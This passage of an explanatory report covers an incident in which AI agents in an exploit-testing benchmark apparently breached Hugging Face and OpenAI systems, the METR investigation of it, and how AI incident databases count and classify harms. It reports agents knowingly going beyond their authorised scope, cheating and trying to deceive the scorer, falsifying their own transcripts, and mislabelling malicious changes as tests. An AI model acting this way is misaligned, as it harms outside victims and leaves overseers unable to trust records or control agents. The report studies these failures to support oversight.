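Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies had collected their records separately, so the match is good evidence that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

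The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers wrote the latter with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

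### What records did the investigators have?

METR's team worked mainly from two sets of records. The first was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which the team reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens.

At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of these to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered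 roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI invited the team back and provided a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team drew another 100 messages, and this time traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked six more to a particular agent. It concluded that agents in the new set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. If the true share were only 95%, the chance of linking at least 99 of 100 messages to an agent would be about 4%, so the sample supports a figure above 95%, though not by a wide margin.

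The transcripts had gaps, partly because some of the agents' environments had reset and wiped recent history. In its reasoning, one agent mentions finding messages under its own name that it had no record of writing. Allowing for these gaps, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity. The test's sample came only from the main board, so it could not measure messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. METR's searches of the transcripts suggested that such messages were a small minority.

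The extra visits changed METR's findings as well as its confidence in them. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. It had also assumed that "PHASEONE", which appears throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, but learned from the fuller set of messages that it was the name of an agent.

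### What were the agents trying to do?

METR inferred the agents' motives mostly from their reasoning text. It looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasons they gave around the time they joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, or reach it | 97 |
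| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that produced a correct flag for any task. Because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer, the software that decides whether an agent has completed its task, to examine their transcripts and reject a flag they had not earned. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and hundreds of agents broke into another company largely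 to learn how to get around this check. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flag.

OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly interested in how the scorer worked. In METR's labels, this was the primary motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the primary motive for about 30%. METR's account has more detailed evidence, but the same AI model judged which motive was primary, and the team did not have time to check the labels closely. An agent looking at earlier attempts might also have wanted either a solution or clues about scoring. The labels therefore support METR's view that answers were not the only goal, but they are weaker evidence for the exact split.

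The difference affects what a developer should fix. If agents are only looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet removes much of the incentive. But an agent trying to find out how its work will be scored has a reason to probe any system that might hold that information, including the developer's own.

METR's evidence is clearer on whether the agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions. In the transcripts that METR read, one agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the breach, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break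 things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but not their reasoning.

At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, but none of them did so. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, these were mostly failures of decision-making, since the agents had noticed and understood the limit. Clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

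### How well did they coordinate?

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up work, kept mailboxes and developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. One agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The rules worked less well in another case, where an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when none replied.

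A single agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%, but even 15% would be a lot of influence for one agent among hundreds.

Some agents also accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks in order to run experiments for the others. This is better evidence of cooperation than friendly messages, because it involved a sacrifice. However, many had already concluded that their tasks were lost, and other agents pressured them to volunteer.

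METR could not establish how much the coordination achieved. The agents reached some goals that a lone agent probably could not have, but by 13 July they had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process ended their runs. If so, the records can't show how far the attack would have gone.

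### Causes in the test and in training

Both reports identify impossible tasks as a contextual factor. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

This strong association does not prove that impossibility was the cause. Agents with harder tasks may have worked longer, and OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Investigators could separate these explanations by giving some agents impossible tasks and others very hard but solvable ones, with the same budget for both.

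OpenAI looked for system factors by reviewing the model's training, including the model's reasoning text. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the model, and that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had increased during one of them. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Agents had also occasionally left messages for one another during training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

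These findings make it plausible that training contributed to the breach. To show that it did, OpenAI would need to compare the model with one trained without those rewards, and it has not reported such a comparison. METR could not check this part of the explanation because OpenAI had excluded training from the investigation.

OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the simple instructions used in research and then with the software and system prompt from its commercial products. In preliminary results, the rate was lower by a factor of more than 100 with the commercial setup. This is encouraging for customers who use both the software and the prompt, but OpenAI changed them together, so the result doesn't show how much either would lower the rate alone.

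METR could not run any such test on the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that the investigators had only records of what the model had done and could not test their explanations on it.

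### Records that the agents had altered

These agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify logs, which investigators normally treat as neutral records. A falsified transcript would show a different command or result from the real one. METR found clear evidence of this work in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small, obvious test. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

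More skilful tampering would be harder to find, and METR's search missed some cases that the team already knew about. METR still doubts that there was much hidden falsification, because it would expect to see some attempts that were better than the crude tests but not perfectly concealed. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the agents having improved gradually and left traces along the way.

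OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both accounts can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, and neither report explains whether they do.

Hashing the logs would not have solved this problem, because the false result was already in the transcript when the system stored it. Investigators need a second record from somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as a network tap. Hugging Face's own logs served this purpose for part of the attack.

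Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrative control of its host system the day before. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages during the period it studied. It considers later changes unlikely, since the agents had little reason to make them, but it could not rule them out.

### How far can anyone trust the reasoning text?

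The agents seem to have treated their reasoning as private. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The agents tried hard to disguise their actions, but METR found no evidence that they disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests, without being sure, that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. If so, that precaution made the investigation much easier.

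Candid reasoning can still be incomplete, as discussed earlier under faithfulness. Inferring a motive from it is safest when the text and the actions agree, as when an agent writes about deceiving the scorer and then tests a way to do it. It is harder to show that a motive was absent. METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but very rarely about deceiving people. Yet some agents labelled malicious changes to Hugging Face's files as harmless diagnostics or tests, which would mislead any person who read the labels.

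The investigators also read only a small part of the reasoning themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, label behaviour and write well over 1,000 pages of summaries. The model made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

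GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so it was in effect helping to investigate its own conduct. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them. A second model from another developer could have repeated some of the labelling and shown where the results depended on which model read the transcripts. It might have had some of the same blind spots, but it would not have taken part in the incident. The investigation realistically needed AI help because three people could not have read a thousand transcripts of that length in six days.

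Members of the public can check even less. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the published version, and METR paraphrased others. Readers who doubt METR's interpretation of a paraphrased passage cannot check it against the original.

### Warnings, detection and disclosure

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and failed to act on others. The table compares the related events, using the dates in the two August reports. OpenAI described the earlier events, and the later attack on its own systems, at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

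| Event | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned of it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training, May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | 5 August | None by METR |
| Agents take control of the shared package service, from 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring, 27 June and 5 July | 5 August | METR saw one transcript |
| Agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face's records and METR |
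| Agents attack OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring, the same day | By 5 August | Outside METR's scope |

After OpenAI's tools raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The employee on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the agents had been communicating, or understand why it mattered. Agents started a new message board on 8 July.

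More sensitive monitoring would therefore not have been enough, because someone had already seen the important fact and had not passed it to the people who could have acted on it. Human-factors investigators look for this kind of organisational cause, but Ezell and colleagues' three categories have no obvious place for it. Their system factors cover the agent's design and training, not the company's chain of command. The aviation scheme they draw on does include supervision and organisational influences, and investigators of AI incidents would do well to keep those levels.

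The event with an outside victim, Hugging Face, became public soonest. Hugging Face had its own records and reasons to publish, so OpenAI could not decide alone when people would find out. By contrast, OpenAI published its account of the unauthorised messages about ten weeks after they were first observed in May. Anthropic also took months to report some breaches. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

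OpenAI revised its description of the incident several times as it learned more, and the notice it published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) carries dated updates. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company later added the limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that its Astra model was not involved. He argues that such corrections are not a sign of failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at each point. The August report adds that a different model from Astra's family, trained differently in its final stages, had regained administrative control of the package service on 19 July.

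### How independent was the investigation?

METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis, but OpenAI's main influence was over what the team could study. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. One, which OpenAI had added, was about whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This question was fair and its answer useful, but it directed attention to the test, while training, safeguards and OpenAI's own response were out of scope.

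Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. METR gives a longer period, but almost all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later, so its report contains little about the warnings in May and June. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked as one team on one report, so the two organisations don't provide separate checks on OpenAI.

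OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's researchers also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which any body that depends on invitations will face in every investigation.

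Even so, the investigation was more than a formality. METR's sampling exposed gaps in the first set of transcripts, and OpenAI responded by supplying a far better one. METR also published findings on motive and on altered records that do not fully match OpenAI's own account. A review that OpenAI fully controlled would probably have removed those differences.

In July, METR had proposed a broader investigation in two parts, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish the facts, including which safeguards were active and how the agents reasoned. They would then look for root causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The work at OpenAI covered much of the first part and none of the second.

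A commenter on the *LessWrong* copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blames OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests legislation to require this after serious incidents. Legal powers would let investigators choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval. Investigators would still need willing help from the company's staff, because METR often had to ask OpenAI's researchers how the datasets were assembled.

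Compulsory powers would help most with evidence that a company has good reasons to withhold. For example, OpenAI still has the research model in restricted storage. An investigator with the right to run it in a sealed environment could test whether it still tried to break out when given solvable tasks or when the message board was removed.

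## What can a collection of incidents show about deployed systems?

A thorough investigation can show how one system failed, but not how common such failures are. Several organisations therefore collect large numbers of incidents. Their collections record which kinds of harm AI systems have caused, and often how. They are much less useful for estimating how often systems fail, because they contain only cases that somebody noticed and made public.

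### How cases enter the collections

The table compares four collections. The counts come from the AI Incident Database in mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 2 December, and Agarwal and Nene, who recorded the size of the AIAAIC repository in May 2024.

| Collection | How cases enter | Who classifies them | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report, which editors review | Editors | ID numbers up to 1828 |
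| OECD monitor | Software searches a news feed every day | Language models | About 19,565 incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC repository | Anyone can submit a case, which reviewers check | Reviewers | 905 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | It takes its cases from the AI Incident Database | Language models | No separate cases |

The AI Incident Database gives each event one ID number, to which editors can attach many news articles, court filings and other reports. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a new ID requires a specific event, adequate evidence, and a harm or near harm that an AI system helped to cause. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They don't decide whether every allegation is true.

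An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually isn't. The invented coding agent's blocked transfer would therefore probably not qualify if the filter was part of the agent's own system, although the database's short definition seems to cover it. The rule keeps out many routine cases, but it also prevents anyone from using the database to learn how often built-in safeguards act.

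The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups articles about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. Another model checks whether the event is already in the monitor. Roughly 30 of about 1,000 AI-related events a day become entries.

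"Hazard" is a broad category. The entries for 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister warning students about deepfakes. Neither warning is about something a particular system did, so the monitor's total is not a count of failures.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It still covers controversies as well as incidents. For example, it lists Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, which might not count as an incident under other definitions.

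### Sorting cases by cause and harm

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents. For the invented case of the traffic lights that injured a cyclist, CSET's taxonomy would classify the harm as a physical injury. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy would record what the software was for, what technology it used and the technical cause, marked as known or only potential. MIT's causal taxonomy would record whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

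The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that none covered the whole database, so a chart based on one may leave out many cases. MIT's tracker addresses this by using language models to apply five taxonomies to the database's incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how reliably incidents can be classified. Two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then settled on joint answers, which the researchers used to score eight language models. On all five taxonomies, Claude Opus 4.6's answers, with improved instructions, agreed with the joint answers at least as well as the reviewers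 had agreed with each other.

That is a low standard for severity, and the researchers had improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents. Until they run the larger test they plan, a chart showing that incidents are becoming more or less severe deserves little weight, whether people or models made the ratings.

### Counts and trends

Additions to the AI Incident Database have accelerated. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 new IDs for August to October 2025, and the February 2026 roundup lists 108 for the next three months. Judging by the ID numbers, another 109 were added from February to April 2026, 148 from May to July, and about 210 from August to mid-November. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

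The OECD's monitor has also grown faster. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 new incident reports a month in 2025. The total rose from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to 19,565 on 2 December, a rate of about 860 a month. The 2025 average may not include hazards, so the real increase could be smaller. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

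### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes an incident, and how often an incident reaches the collection:

R = N × p × d

Suppose the number of incident reports rises from 100 to 150 while use of a system doubles. Reports per use have fallen by a quarter, because 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. But the chance that one use causes an incident has fallen by a quarter only if the chance that someone reports an incident and an editor or program records it has stayed the same.

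| Chance that an incident is recorded | What happened to the risk per use |
|---|---|
| Stayed the same | Fell by 25% |
| Rose by half, because the press became more interested | Fell by 50% |
| Fell by half, because the press lost interest | Rose by 50% |

The count of 150 fits all three cases. To tell them apart, an analyst would need separate evidence about use and about reporting.

Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on who is looking for them. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents, and *The Guardian* was the most common source. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, well-known companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented.

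One editor's choice of what to search can change where incidents seem to happen and how fast they seem to be increasing. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos led him to search older local coverage. The search preserved cases that the international press had largely missed, but it does not show whether Kosovo has more incidents than its neighbours. Without those 15 cases, the increase over the previous three months would have been 24 instead of 39.

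Duplicate entries can inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a long court case may appear several times. The AI Incident Database attaches later articles to the original ID, but it may give separate IDs to a fraud campaign and to one notable fraud within it. A single entry can also cover many incidents, as the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does with more than 300.

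Incident reports often leave unclear which system was involved. In Incident 1828, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in late October, while the firm Trajectory Labs was testing the agents. Epoch did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones took part, so readers cannot use the incident as evidence about any particular model. Even a product name may not identify the model, since a company can replace the model and keep the name.

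Comparing companies also requires a denominator, a measure of how much people used each system. Suppose one robotaxi company has 10 collisions in 50 million miles and another has two in one million miles. The first has five times as many collisions, but the second has 10 times as many per mile. Miles work well enough for cars, but the right measure for an AI agent could be users, tasks, hours or actions. Developers know most of these numbers for their own systems and could publish them with their incident totals.

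### What does an absence of incidents show?

A company that knows how often people have used its system can learn something from a clean record. If each use has a chance p of failing and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. For large n, it is approximately:

p = 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a system has been used n times without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about one failure in 3,300 uses. The record therefore cannot exclude a rate of one in 5,000, because a system with that rate would have about a 14% chance of getting through 10,000 uses without failing.

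The formula assumes that the company detects every failure. If its monitor detects a share d of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). A monitor that detects half of the failures doubles the bound to 6 in 10,000. The table shows how many uses without a detected failure a company would need to rule out different failure rates with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to exclude | Every failure detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
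|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, no number of uses without a flag can bound how often that failure happens. One example is deception that the system successfully hides.

The uses must also be independent and similar to future ones. If a customer sends the same form to a system 10,000 times, the company learns little about how the system handles other forms. An update that changes the model makes the old record less informative, because the new version may fail in ways the old one did not.

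Finding no incidents in a public database is much weaker evidence than a company's own clean record, because the searcher usually knows neither n nor d and so can't apply the formula. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as evidence that a country or industry has no incidents.

### What studies of many incidents have found

The collections show what kinds of harm get reported. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification of cases from the AI Incident Database, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half. The share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell.

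A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer cases. If such failures went from 40 of 100 incidents to 45 of 150, their share would drop from 40% to 30% even though there were more of them. The growth in fraud is more plausibly real, because convincing fake voices and videos have become cheap to make. But its size is uncertain, since fraud victims often go to the police or the press, while people who get a poor answer from a chatbot rarely do.

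*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of coverage grew over time, some shrank, and others rose and fell. The paper presents these as patterns in media coverage, so they could help a regulator see what the public is hearing about, but not which risk is growing fastest.

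To find cases that the press may never cover, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched transcripts posted on the social network X for AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want. This method can reveal behaviour in ordinary use, but only if a user notices it and posts the transcript, so it would miss anything a system successfully concealed from its user. People may also be more likely to post strange or funny cases than dull ones.

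The OECD's entry covers more than 300 incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. The Loss of Control Observatory, which UK AISI funds, counted these incidents, and the total was nearly double June's. People were probably using more agents, and they may also have been quicker to notice and report such behaviour because the breach of Hugging Face became public that month. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the average agent became twice as likely to misbehave.

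The choice of collection can change which problems seem most important. Atherton's summary of the 148 incidents added between May and July has 27 cases of scams and impersonation and only 11 in the category that covers agents and cybersecurity. Agents might seem like a minor problem to someone who read only that summary, but like the main one to someone who read only the Observatory's count.

Collecting more incidents would not remove all uncertainty. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and the systems involved is unavoidable. A study of thousands of brief news reports may therefore reveal less about causes than a few investigations with full logs.

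### The comparison with aviation

Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, after decades of improvements to safety systems and training. Confidential reporting is part of that effort. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly.

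This works because people who see a mistake often have a reason to hide it, and the scheme gives them a reason to report it instead. Engineers at AI companies are in a similar position, so a protected channel could reveal many near misses that never reach the press. In April 2025, the nonprofit MITRE launched the closest existing scheme, which lets companies confidentially report tampering with models, voice cloning and other malicious acts. It seems less suited to cases in which a system misbehaved without being attacked.

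Lessons from AI incidents can go out of date sooner than lessons from aviation incidents. An aircraft design may fly for decades, so a lesson from one flight applies to thousands of later ones. Developers often replace AI models within months, so a model may be out of use by the time an agency has gathered enough reports to see a pattern. A reporting scheme for AI should take particular care to collect details about permissions, passwords and test environments, because lessons about these last longer than lessons about one model's behavior.

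A single model may also run inside thousands of products. The same fault could appear as a billing error at one company and a medical mistake at another, and the companies might not realise that the two had a common cause. Reports would need to name the exact model version so that an agency could connect them. A developer can correct a fault in a shared model for every customer at once, which is an advantage over aircraft, but the correction may introduce new faults just as widely.

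Another difference from aviation is that some AI incidents involve intentional harm. Pilots want to land safely and can describe what went wrong, but a fraudster has no reason to report a successful scam. Confidential reporting would therefore do little about the fastest-growing category in MIT's data. It also would not produce failure rates. Aviation investigators use voluntary reports to find hazards, but they need separate records of accidents and flights to calculate rates.

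### Revising a safety case or a forecast

One incident can disprove a claim that something never happens, but evidence against a claim about frequency builds up more gradually. Suppose a safety case allows at most one serious failure in 100,000 uses, and the company finds one in the first 10,000. If the claim were true, the chance of at least one failure by then would be no more than about 10%, which is a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't disprove it. The chance of at least two independent failures would be less than 0.5%, so if the company found two, it should reject the claim.

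The cause of a failure may matter more than the number of failures. Suppose a company detected no failures in 10,000 uses. It believed its monitor caught 90% of failures, so it put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 3,000. If investigators later find that the monitor catches only 30%, the bound for those uses rises to one in 1,000, even though nobody has found any failures among them. Every other part of the safety case that relies on the monitor needs revising too. A company should also reopen its safety case when the same model fails in someone else's product, unless it can show that its own safeguards address the cause.

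A forecaster first has to decide whether to predict harm or reports of harm. Reports are easier to predict and to check later, but their number depends partly on the choices of journalists and editors. Recent counts also tend to be incomplete because editors add some incidents late. Of the 122 incidents they added from May 2026 (Incidents 1471 to 1592), at least 47 happened before 2026. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years continue to change.

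Forecasters can correct for such delays, as epidemiologists do when they estimate current infections from incomplete reports. If 40% of a year's incidents are usually recorded after the year ends, 300 recorded by the end of December would suggest an eventual total of 500. A forecaster could then model the total and the share of each kind of harm separately, and give a range instead of a single number. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI incident analysis as still at an early stage, while forecasting is established practice in fields such as aviation and cybersecurity. A sudden change in what AI agents can do could make any forecast based on past counts useless.

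### Do past incidents reveal the worst risks?

Some researchers treat incidents as the best evidence of real risk. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that tests of scheming may produce behaviour that would not occur in real use, which makes it hard for governments to judge how serious scheming is. An incident involves real users, tools and permissions, so nobody can dismiss it as artificial. It can also reveal a danger that no test designer had thought of.

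The opposing view is that the worst failures will be missing from the records because they are rare. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade. If it doesn't happen, the record will look the same as if the risk were zero. AI makes this problem worse, because future systems may do damage that no past system could have done.

Near misses and minor incidents provide some evidence about disasters, because a disaster may begin in the same way. The agents that breached Hugging Face killed nobody, but they coordinated an attack and tried to falsify their own records, and a far more harmful event could involve both behaviours. If there were 1,000 such precursors a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of turning into a disaster, the chance of a disaster in any year would be about 10%.

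A good reporting system could show how often precursors occur, but not how likely each one is to lead to a disaster. If none of 1,000 precursors has led to a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on that probability. With 1,000 precursors a year, that would still allow an average of three disasters a year. To estimate the probability better, a developer has to test its safeguards directly and find out whether one weakness could defeat several of them at once.

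The weight incidents deserve therefore depends on the kind of harm. For frequent failures, such as scams and false quotations in court filings, records of real cases are better evidence than laboratory tests if someone also measures how often the systems are used and how often failures are reported. For rare disasters, a serious precursor should raise the estimated risk quickly, but a year without incidents should lower it only slightly. These risks still require staged tests, even though a model may behave differently when it detects one, because collecting enough real cases would mean letting disasters happen first.
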